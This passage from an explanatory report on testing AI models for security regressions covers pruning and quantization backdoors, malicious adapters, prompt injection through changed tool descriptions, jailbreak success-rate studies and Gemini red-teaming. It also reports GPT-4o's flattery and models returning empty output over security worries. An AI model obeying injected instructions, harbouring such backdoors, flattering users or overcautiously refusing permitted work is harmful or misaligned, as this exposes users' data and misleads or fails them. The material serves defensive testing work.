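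*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) measured both accidental damage and a deliberate attack, using three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. An unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 7.7% of 300 harmful requests. Removing 20% of its weights raised the rate to at most 9.3%, while removing half raised it to as much as 29.0%. The damage was greatest when the pruning method had to remove two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some hardware can process faster.

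The attack planted harmful behaviour in weights that users would probably keep when pruning the model, and cancelled it out with weights they would probably remove. Pruning therefore restored the harmful behaviour. Across three models, the rate of harmful answers was between 2.0% and 9.3% before pruning and reached 95.7% afterwards. Before pruning, the attacked version of Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original, with a rate of 2.0% compared with 7.3%. Under one pruning setting, however, its rate rose to only 19.3%, close to the 18.7% of an unattacked model pruned the same way.

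Egashira and colleagues tried several defences, including scoring the weights on harmful requests paired with refusals instead of ordinary text. With the pruning method SparseGPT, this reduced harmful answers from 36.0–89.3% to 0.1–3.7% but lowered general benchmark scores by three to four points. With another method, Wanda, harmful answers remained at 86.7–93.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on a mixture of refusals and ordinary examples removed nearly all the harmful behaviour within five steps, but fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone did not. A user would have to know what had gone wrong to choose the right examples.

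### Adapters and merging

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. In the common LoRA method, a layer with original weights *W* uses *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are small trained matrices. Users can download an adapter from a stranger and attach it to a base model they trust.

Li and colleagues showed that testing this combination at full precision is not enough. They built adapters that behaved normally with a full-precision base model but changed particular decisions once the user quantized the base. The attacker altered neither the base model nor the quantization software. The table gives the share of targeted cases in which each adapter produced the attacker's chosen decision.

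| Adapter's task | Attacker's aim | Full precision | Five methods of 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Label unsafe text as safe | 7.33% | 47.67–94.00% |
| Financial news | Label negative news as neutral | 1.33% | 94.33–100% |
| Choosing a tool | Call a different tool | 0% | 88.00–97.60% |

The attack also worked, though less often, with quantization programs that Li and colleagues had not used to build it. Its success rates with these programs were 40.33–77.80% at 4 bits and 12.05–15.67% at 8 bits. Simple statistics on the adapters' weights were almost the same as those for harmless adapters.

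Their proposed defence is a paired audit, which runs the same labelled cases before and after quantization. For each group of cases *c*, such as unsafe texts, the tester calculates

*H*(*c*) = (cases answered correctly before and wrongly after) / (all cases in the group),

and rejects the combination if any group exceeds a set limit. Suppose a moderation adapter correctly labels 55 of 60 unsafe texts at full precision. After quantization, it gets 20 of those 55 wrong but corrects 3 of its earlier mistakes. *H* is 20/60, or 33%, because corrections do not cancel new errors. Comparing overall accuracy would show a smaller fall of 17 cases, or 28%.

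The audit detected the attacked adapters in 99–100% of trials and wrongly rejected harmless ones in at most 4%. But these figures depend on the limits Li and colleagues chose, which were 12.5% for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks. On those two tasks, an attack that corrupted 40% of one group's decisions would have passed. An attack on a kind of case missing from the audit would also pass. When an adapter failed the audit, fine-tuning it on up to 256 trusted examples, with the quantized base in place, cut the attack's average success rate to between 0% and 5.93%. Pruning the adapter left most of the attack intact.

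Merging permanently adds an adapter's weights to the base model, or combines several models into one. It can weaken security even if every component is harmless on its own, so the team has to test the merged model itself. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and a harmful request scores 3. Two adapters each lower the score by 2. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, because the score is 1, but with both the score falls to −1 and the model complies.

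Merging can also change how often an attack succeeds. When Li and colleagues merged their adapters into the base model before quantizing it, the average attack success rate fell from 75.34% to 53.80% on moderation and from 94.40% to 62.56% on tool selection. But rates for individual methods ranged from 1.60% to 98.40%, so merging is not a dependable defence. Li and colleagues also cite research in which attackers trained one malicious adapter and merged it into many useful ones.

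### Changes in serving software

The same weights can produce different answers in different serving software. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If a model gives "Sorry" and "Sure" almost equal scores as the first word of its response, that difference can determine whether it refuses. Serving software also formats the conversation and controls how much of it to keep and how randomly to choose each word. If new software shortens long conversations by dropping the oldest text, it may remove the system prompt and the security rules in it.

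Li and colleagues cite research in which approximating a model's internal calculations to save time weakened its safety training. An attacker who controls the serving software can change the system prompt, switch off a filter or substitute another model without needing a dormant backdoor.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises the three accidental faults described in Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem of its Claude service. The faults affected the Claude Sonnet 4 model while the interface customers used stayed the same. They included routing errors, which affected up to 16% of requests, and output corruption, which inserted stray characters such as those from foreign alphabets. The summary concerns performance and gives no evidence that the faults helped attackers.

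The case still matters for security testing because requests to the same model name could reach systems that behaved differently. If all of a tester's requests had reached working servers, the results would have been accurate for those servers but not for requests that went elsewhere. Repeating the test a few times might not have revealed the difference unless some of the new requests took a faulty route.

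### A hosted model that changes behind the same name

A company that rents access to a model can't see its weights or stop the provider from changing them. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, described in the opening section, was one such change. Chishti and colleagues cite an older study of GPT-4 in which the share of generated programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting could account for much of that fall, but such a change can still break an assistant's permission check if the check expects tool requests in a particular form.

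Chishti and colleagues looked for changes by sending 25 programming requests to seven Claude models through the public website, three to five times each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a change in the serving system, but the evidence is weak, because a model with a constant 20% failure rate on that test would still pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). They acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell whether a different result comes from new weights, new safety rules, changes in serving or ordinary randomness.

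The email team can reduce this risk by asking for a dated version of the model and advance notice of changes. Neither is a guarantee, because Ristea and Mavroudis got many different system labels even from the dated names they tested. The team therefore has to compare the model's behaviour over time, separately from deciding whether to adopt an announced update.

### Tools, documents and memories that change

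An agent learns what a tool does from a text description, which the tool's supplier can often change without renaming the tool. Suppose a user approves a calendar tool described as "adds meetings to your calendar". A month later, the supplier the user trusted carries out a prompt injection by adding a sentence that tells the agent to include the user's recent emails in every calendar entry. The agent reads the new sentence as part of its instructions, although the user never approved it.

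The team can save a copy of the approved description and, if a later version differs, block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The saved copy should also include the types of input the tool accepts, because a new field, such as "attachments", could give the tool access to more data. This protects the assistant only from visible changes. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change what the tool does with the data without changing the description.

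A malicious email may sit in the document store for months before a user's question causes the assistant to retrieve it. Harmless emails can also cause problems, because as thousands of them arrive, the search may stop returning the company's policy on confidential files and instead return a longer discussion that contradicts it.

Memory can make such changes last longer, because the assistant may keep a note from a malicious email after the email is gone. The team can record the source of each note, delete old notes that nobody has confirmed, and run security tests on recent copies of the store and memory. It should record the date and contents of the copy used in each test. With an append-only log of every addition and deletion, the team can then see what has changed since the last test, but not whether the new material is malicious.

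### Tying a test result to what runs

Security teams use several methods to check whether a running system matches the one they tested, but none of these methods shows that the tested system was secure.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to the tested file | What the software does with the file after loading it |
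| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer tested it, or someone stole the key |
| Inventory of components | With hashes, that the listed components match | Anything missing from the list |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip reported the software it had loaded | Flaws in that software, and parts that run elsewhere |
| Statistical fingerprint | Behaviour on chosen prompts has, or has not, detectably changed | Rare behaviour, and the cause of any change |

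A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of a model's weights produces a different hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The email team can record the hash of the weights it tested and compare it with the hash of those it is about to launch. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. This comparison can't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the team recorded the first hash.

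Comparing hashes can also miss Li and colleagues' attack. The attack depends on the user quantizing the base model and then combining it with the adapter, so both could have the same hashes in the audit and in the final product. Some serving software quantizes a model while loading it, without changing the file on disk. The team therefore also has to record the quantization method and settings, and preferably hash the quantized weights.

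A digital signature adds evidence about where a file came from. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This prevents a stranger from passing off altered weights as the developer's own. It does not protect against a dishonest developer, or an honest one who unknowingly signed a model with a backdoor.

An inventory, sometimes called a bill of materials, lists everything the system needs. For the email assistant, it would include the weights, adapters, system prompt, filter, tool descriptions, permissions and serving software, with a version or hash for each. Recording the quantization only as "4-bit" would leave out details that can matter. When Li and colleagues changed only the sample text that one quantization method used, the success rate of their attack on tool choice fell from 96.80% to as low as 32.80%.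 The team can hash the finished list to give the whole configuration one identifier. Developers can file such a record before their own staff use the model.

All of these checks rely on an honest report of what is running. Hardware attestation provides evidence of this from the machine itself. A chip with this feature hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The team sends a new random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that the operator can't reuse an old report. To cover the model as well, the software that the chip has hashed must hash the weights and add the result to the report.

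The attestation report describes one protected environment, so the team has to make sure that its requests go there. The environment can put an encryption key in the report, which the team can use to encrypt its requests so that only that environment can read them. Even then, the team has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the hardware's protections. Attestation also doesn't cover a mail tool or document store on another machine.

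### Fingerprints when the weights are out of reach

Many providers offer customers neither weights nor attestation, so the team can compare only the model's responses. The team sends a fixed set of prompts when it tests the model and saves the responses. Later, it sends the same prompts again and uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of responses could have come from the same system. Prompts that produce varied answers are often the most useful, because a small change in the model can alter how often each answer appears.

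Suppose the tested model answered "yes" to a borderline question 50% of the time and the running model does so 60% of the time. With *n* responses from each, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 0.7/√*n*. With 50 responses from each model, that is 10 percentage points, as large as the real difference, so the team couldn't tell a real change from chance. With 800 from each, it is about 2.5 points, and the difference would be clear.

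Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. If a routing error affects 16% of requests, 20 independent prompts have a 97% chance of hitting it at least once. If it affects 0.5%, the chance is about 10%. Even then, the faulty response must look different enough for the team to notice. Spreading the prompts over different times, places and accounts helps, because routing may depend on all three.

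A changed fingerprint shows that the responses have changed, but not whether the system has become less secure. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence than a matching hash, since two different models can answer a limited set of prompts the same way. Chishti and colleagues point out that fingerprints can also fail to cover the requirements of a particular application. The email assistant's team should therefore include malicious emails and forbidden requests among its prompts. These prompts could still fail to reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

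## Comparing each new version with the last

When a provider announces a new version of the model behind the email assistant, the team has to decide whether to replace the old one. It can do this at a release gate, a checkpoint that a version passes only if it meets stated conditions. Most of the evidence comes from a regression suite, a set of tests that the team repeats for every version to find regressions, which are properties that held in the old version but fail in the new one.

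A better average score doesn't rule out a regression. In tests of models that are now old, *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a newer version of GPT-4o wrote programs that ran faster but were correct less often. An average can also hide a security failure. Suppose a test suite has 900 ordinary requests and 100 attacks. The old version handles 810 requests correctly and resists 99 attacks, while the new one handles 855 and resists 80. The overall score rises from 90.9% to 93.5%, even though the attack success rate rises from 1% to 20%.

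### The steps of a release gate

Chishti and colleagues designed a gate for companies that rent a model and can't control its updates. For the email assistant, it would work like this:

1. The team writes down how the assistant must behave, with numbers that a test can check. Chishti and colleagues call this list a production contract. "Resist prompt injection" is too vague for it, but "send the attacker's message in at most 1% of attempts" is specific enough.
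2. The team sorts its tests by the risk they address and scores each group separately.
3. It runs the old and new versions on the same tests under the same conditions, several times each, and records the model's name and the time of every run.
4. It compares each group's result with the requirement and with the old version's result.
5. If every group passes, the team adopts the new version. If a group fails, the team tries a repair, such as rewording the system prompt, and repeats the tests. If no repair works, it rejects the version.

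The team can reject a new version only if the provider still offers the old one, or if another model has already passed the gate and can be used instead.

In the example that Chishti and colleagues give, an assistant writes programs for a company's servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may fail a security check. The email team's contract might look like this:

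| Risk group | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | At most 1% of attempts succeed, and the rate rises by less than 1 point | Strangers can attempt it at any time |
| Mail to outside addresses | The permission check blocks every test message | The check is conventional code, so the team can demand a perfect score |
| Tool calls | Every call has the format that the permission check expects | The check might misread a malformed call |
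| Ordinary work | The assistant completes at least 95% of tasks | A version that refused everything would pass the security tests |

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts tests into six groups: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and deliberate misuse. The instability group covers the effects of changes such as a new prompt template or an altered document collection, so the email team should send those changes through the gate too.

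The team should also add every attack that has worked to its regression suite. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one of their 150 small models and tried them on others. On a model from a separate pretraining run with the same data, the prompts succeeded 93.1% as often as on the first model. On a model with the same base and reordered safety training, they succeeded 99.4% as often. Old attacks are therefore a good test of whether old weaknesses remain, but they can miss new ones, so the team also has to search for new attacks.

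### A small trial of the procedure

Chishti and colleagues tried this procedure by sending seven Claude models the 25 programming requests described in the previous section. The requests fell into three groups: authentication, data validation and structured output. The requirements included passing set tests, producing valid output in the JSON format, and returning code without explanation.

Authentication and database functions mostly stayed the same from model to model, while structured output varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data. When a request was missing some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but three newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. This caution may have been justified, but a program that needed the data would still have failed.

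The trial shows that people can write such requirements and that separate groups can reveal changes an average would hide. It doesn't show that the gate catches security regressions, because Chishti and colleagues sent no attacks and set their thresholds by intuition. They leave open how many runs a gate needs. Their three to five runs per request are far too few to test a 95% requirement. Even if every run passes, a team needs 59 independent runs to claim with 95% confidence that the true pass rate is above 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

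### How many attacks to try

The same reasoning gave the bound of about 1% for the 300 failed emails in the opening section. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who also makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance down to 5%, the true rate would have to be below about 0.017%. Showing that would take roughly 17,500 attempts without a success.

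Comparing two versions takes more attempts than most people expect. Suppose the old version's rate is *p*₁ and the new version's is *p*₂. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. The number of independent attempts it needs for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

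| Old rate | New rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |

With 300 attempts per version, the team would notice a rise from 1% to 2% less than one time in five, but it would usually notice a rise from 1% to 5%.

Small suites are a problem in practice too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark to compare versions of two open models. In comparisons where he found little or no change, the smallest difference this set could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 percentage points. After he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, its refusal rate fell from 87% to 79%. An 8-point drop could be a serious regression, but the set was too small to show whether it was real.

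### Pairing the results

The team can learn more from the same number of attacks by sending each one to both versions and comparing the results attack by attack. Some attacks are much stronger than others, and this pairing ensures that both versions face the same mixture. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks with text and images, the particular prompt accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did.

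Suppose the team sends 400 malicious emails to each version, once each.

| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version resists** | 339 | 21 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 35 |

The old version fails on 40 emails (10%) and the new one on 56 (14%). If the team had used a different set of 400 emails for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from −0.5 to 8.5 points, so the versions might be equally secure. Because both versions were tested on the same emails, it runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The 374 emails with the same result for both versions don't show which is worse. Of the other 26, only the new version failed on 21. If the versions were equally secure, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 comparisons.

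Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the standard error of a paired difference:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B).

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two versions' scores, and *r* is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 − *r*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this a "free" gain, since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. The gain should be largest for small updates, because Chang and colleagues' models agreed closely when they shared a base model.

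### Repeated attempts on one attack

A team that needs 2,300 attempts could send 23 emails 100 times each, but those attempts would not be independent. An email that fools the assistant once will probably fool it again, so the hundredth attempt adds much less information than a new email would.

In the earlier snapshot test of 20 emails, tried 50 times each, 3% of the runs succeeded. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But if all the successes came from one email, the team effectively has 20 observations, 19 at 0% and one at 60%. The standard error is then 3 points, more than five times as large. A different set of 20 emails might have included no emails that succeeded, or three.

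Miller's remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On three public tests of ordinary ability, where the groups were questions about the same passage or translations of one question, the clustered errors were 1.1 to 3.05 times as large as the simple ones. Repeated attempts at the same attack need to be grouped in the same way.

Repetition still reduces the noise in each attack's measured success rate. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against reducing the noise by making the model always choose its most likely word, because this changes the behaviour under test and, in one of his examples,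 triples the minimum variance. A team whose assistant normally answers with some randomness should test it with that randomness.

Differences between attacks also change the forecast for a persistent attacker. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 300 attempts on any of them will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen request succeed only 1% of the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. With parameters *α* and *β*, the average chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

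1 − B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where B is the beta function. If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 9.9, the average rate for one attempt is 1% and the chance over 300 attempts is about 29%. But an attacker who can choose among many requests will look for the weak ones, so the team should report the rate for each attack as well as the average.

### Testing many groups at once

Testing risk groups separately makes a regression easier to find, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the team compares ten independent groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. About half of all false alarms would be apparent improvements, so a gate that reacts only when a group appears to get worse would raise a false alarm 22% of the time.

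The team could instead test each group at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in any one group would then take about 3,900 attempts per version, up from 2,300, or about 78,000 attempts in total for ten groups and two versions.

It would take less testing to keep the 5% level and retest any group that fails, using new attacks. Only one unchanged group in 400 would fail both tests by chance. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The team has to fix the number of retests before it sees any results. If it reruns a failed group until it passes, a version with that doubling has a 49% chance of passing within three tries.

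### When the test finds no difference

The rule for choosing checkpoints could count a weak test as evidence of safety. To guard against this, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval for the change. The bound shows how large a change the test could have missed.

If the email team will accept a rise of at most 1 point, it might make these decisions:

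| Estimated rise | Confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | −0.5 to 0.7 | Adopt, if the other groups also pass |
| 1.8 points | 1.1 to 2.5 | Repair or reject |
| 0.6 points | −0.6 to 1.8 | Run more tests |

If both versions have a true rate of 1%, the team needs about 1,200 independent attempts on each to have an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 1 percentage point. Pairing would reduce that number.

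Comparing each version only with the last one lets small rises accumulate. Ten updates could each add 0.9 points and pass, leaving the assistant 9 points worse. The contract for prompt injection therefore also has a fixed ceiling of 1%.

### Keeping the conditions the same

The team needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for analysing such comparisons, points out that when one model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Kaplan sampled each version twice and compared the two samples, which he calls a null test. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources or influence for itself, the samples typically differed by about 3 points. Only 2 of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, which is what chance would produce. He also found that readings for the unmodified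 model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

A team comparing two versions should rerun the old one alongside the new one on the same servers instead of relying on last month's results. The tests also have to use the same settings as people will, including whether the model reasons before it answers. Developers can often switch reasoning off to save time and money. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, 75% of which he had made subtly harmful, and compared the resulting model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers.

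| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that declined extra resources or influence | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions | 2% | 42% |

With reasoning on, the first change was within the noise, so a gate that tested only this setting would have missed the damage. The result comes from one small model and deliberately harmful training data, and commercial models may behave differently. Testing both settings is still an easy precaution if the assistant might use both.

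Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of attack success rates is fair only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. That comparison would be unfair however many patients took part. Likewise, both versions of the assistant must be tested on the same kinds of harmful goal, against attackers with the same resources, and with the same definition of success.

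The validity of the comparison depends largely on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out if they are the same for both versions. They may differ if the new version words its refusals differently. Suppose attacks really succeed 3% of the time against both versions, and the judge mistakes 1% of the old version's refusals for successes but 4% of the new version's. The measured success rates will be about 4% and 7%. The team can check whether the judge's errors differ by having people label a sample of responses from each version without knowing which is which.

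### A newer model that did worse

Franco (2026) compared successive models on a much larger scale in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. He attacked three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1) using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In each attack, an open model with its refusals removed rewrote the request to get past the target's safeguards.

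All three models faced two families of attack. In tree search, the attacking model tries several rewordings of a request and refines the most promising ones based on the target's responses. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. An automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and a panel of five judge models from different companies reviewed them. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed that the response was harmful.

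| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 15,652 attempts | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Attack success rate, both families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

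The newest model did worst, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a different attacking model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. He also changed the scorer that guided the tree search. A stronger attacker could therefore explain some of the rise between the last two columns.

Franco doubts that the newer attacking model explains the whole change. He argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates by a similar amount in both families, but persuasion became about 18 times as successful and tree search less than twice as successful. He also argues that a better attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, yet tree search on child-safety requests succeeded 10.17% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.49% against Fable 5.1. The first argument is weak, because a one-shot persuasion attack depends entirely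 on how well the attacking model writes, while tree search gives a weaker model several chances. Franco defends only the direction of the change, not its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but he hasn't done so. A release gate that ran both versions side by side would have avoided the problem.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from its empty replies. Among attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. For the email team, an empty reply stops an attack as well as a refusal does, so the success rate over all attempts is the right one for the gate. The rate among answered attempts indicates how often attacks could succeed if a later update made the model more willing to reply.

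The ranking also depends on the risk group and on how many judges must agree. Cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. For criminal and economic requests, persuasion succeeded 0.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 15.7% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate however many judges had to agree, but when Franco required only one or two votes, Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1.

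A careless judge would also miss some successful attacks, because about a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco sampled from persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 began with wording that sounded like a refusal or a lesson, then supplied the harmful material. No one has checked the panel's verdicts against human labels on a large scale. The panel also reviewed only responses the first scorer had flagged, so it couldn't catch any success the scorer missed. The tests covered the models without the filters and permission checks of a finished product, so the email team can't use these percentages as estimates for its assistant.

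Other studies have found that newer models usually resist attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that attack success generally fell in newer models of the Llama and GPT families, and *SoK* (2026) found a large improvement between earlier and more recent models released from 2023 to 2025. *JailMeter* also suggests why progress may not be steady. Small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks only because they can't follow the instructions, so a more capable version may be easier to exploit. The general trend suggests that an update will pass the gate, but Franco's results, though uncertain, are a reason to run the tests anyway.

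### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a release gate that failed. According to OpenAI, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A security regression could get through a gate in the same way, although this fault was not the result of an attack.

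The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested many adjustments separately, and each of the main changes had looked beneficial by itself. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and gives no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

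Testing every combination of changes would take many runs, because three changes can be present or absent in eight combinations and ten changes in 1,024. A developer can't test them all, but it can run the full test suite on the exact combination it plans to release. If that combination fails, removing one change at a time may identify the cause.

OpenAI did test the combined model, so the separate tests are only part of the explanation.

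| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored questions | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show flattery in enough detail |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | No reported failure | They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery |

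Staff had already discussed the risk of flattery, but no launch test measured it. They had to weigh good metrics against the testers' unease, and they released the update. User approval was an especially poor basis for that decision, because the company had trained the model partly on users' ratings and was now using users' reactions to judge whether the training had worked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure affected many users. Having the old version ready to restore helped OpenAI limit the damage after its release checks had failed to stop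 the update.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches on expert judgement even when the measurements look good. Chishti and colleagues' approach relies instead on measurable thresholds. Thresholds stop a team from excusing a bad result after seeing it, but they can't cover a fault that nobody thought to measure. The email team could keep its thresholds and also name, before testing starts, a few people who may stop a release. If the new version seems wrong to one of them, the release waits until the team has written a test for the suspected fault and run it on both versions.

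## Attack testing that continues after each change

The email team's regression suite contains every attack that has worked against the assistant. Each repair stops more of these attacks, and eventually all of them may fail. A perfect score would then be only weak evidence that a new attack would fail, because the team designed its repairs around the old ones.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that developers can raise a model's score on a public test set without making it more robust, either by training it on published attacks or by tuning its answers to suit a published judge. Attackers also change their methods. When Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected jailbreaks from papers and online forums, they expected exact copies to work poorly because providers block wording that has spread widely, so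 they kept the underlying tricks and wrote new prompts around them.

New parts also create new routes for attack. If the team adds a calendar, a stranger can hide instructions in a meeting invitation, and the malicious emails in the old suite would not test for that. For example, soon after OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, Fortune (2025) reported that a user had shown how a web page could trick the agent into placing a malicious link on the user's clipboard, which the user might later paste.

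### The cycle of attack and repair

Continuing red-teaming repeats the search for attacks whenever the system changes. For the email assistant, one round would work like this:

1. A person or an attacking program searches for an input that makes the current version break a rule.
2. The testers try each apparent success again on new cases. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend recording the test conditions, how often the attack works and where it stops working, so that the defenders can later check the repair.
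3. The engineers repair the system by retraining the model, changing a filter or removing a permission.
4. The team adds the attack and some variants of it to the regression suite.
5. The testers begin a new search against the repaired version, knowing what the engineers changed.

The last step requires an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how much adapting matters. They tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three automatic search methods. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared attacks developed against the undefended model with attacks developed against the defended one. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 combinations.

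In the other eight, the older attacks did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model sometimes gave the search program poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. A search may therefore fail only because the program got stuck, so the team should run its old attacks as well as a new search.

### What repeated testing did for Gemini

Shi and colleagues describe a programme that attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. In each test, a simulated user who has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, asks the model to summarise an email or meeting invitation that contains an attack. The attack succeeds only if the model calls a tool that sends the private information to the attacker.

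Three programs developed the attacks. TAP rewrites an attack in ordinary language and keeps the versions that bring the model closest to the forbidden action. Actor-Critic uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. The researchers then tested each attack on conversations the programs had not used, so the attack had to work without knowledge of the user's private information.

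To repair the weakness, the researchers generated thousands of variations on successful attacks, paired them with safe responses and used them in training Gemini 2.5. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% with Gemini 2.0 to 18% with Gemini 2.5. The researchers then searched for new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each program found.

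| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
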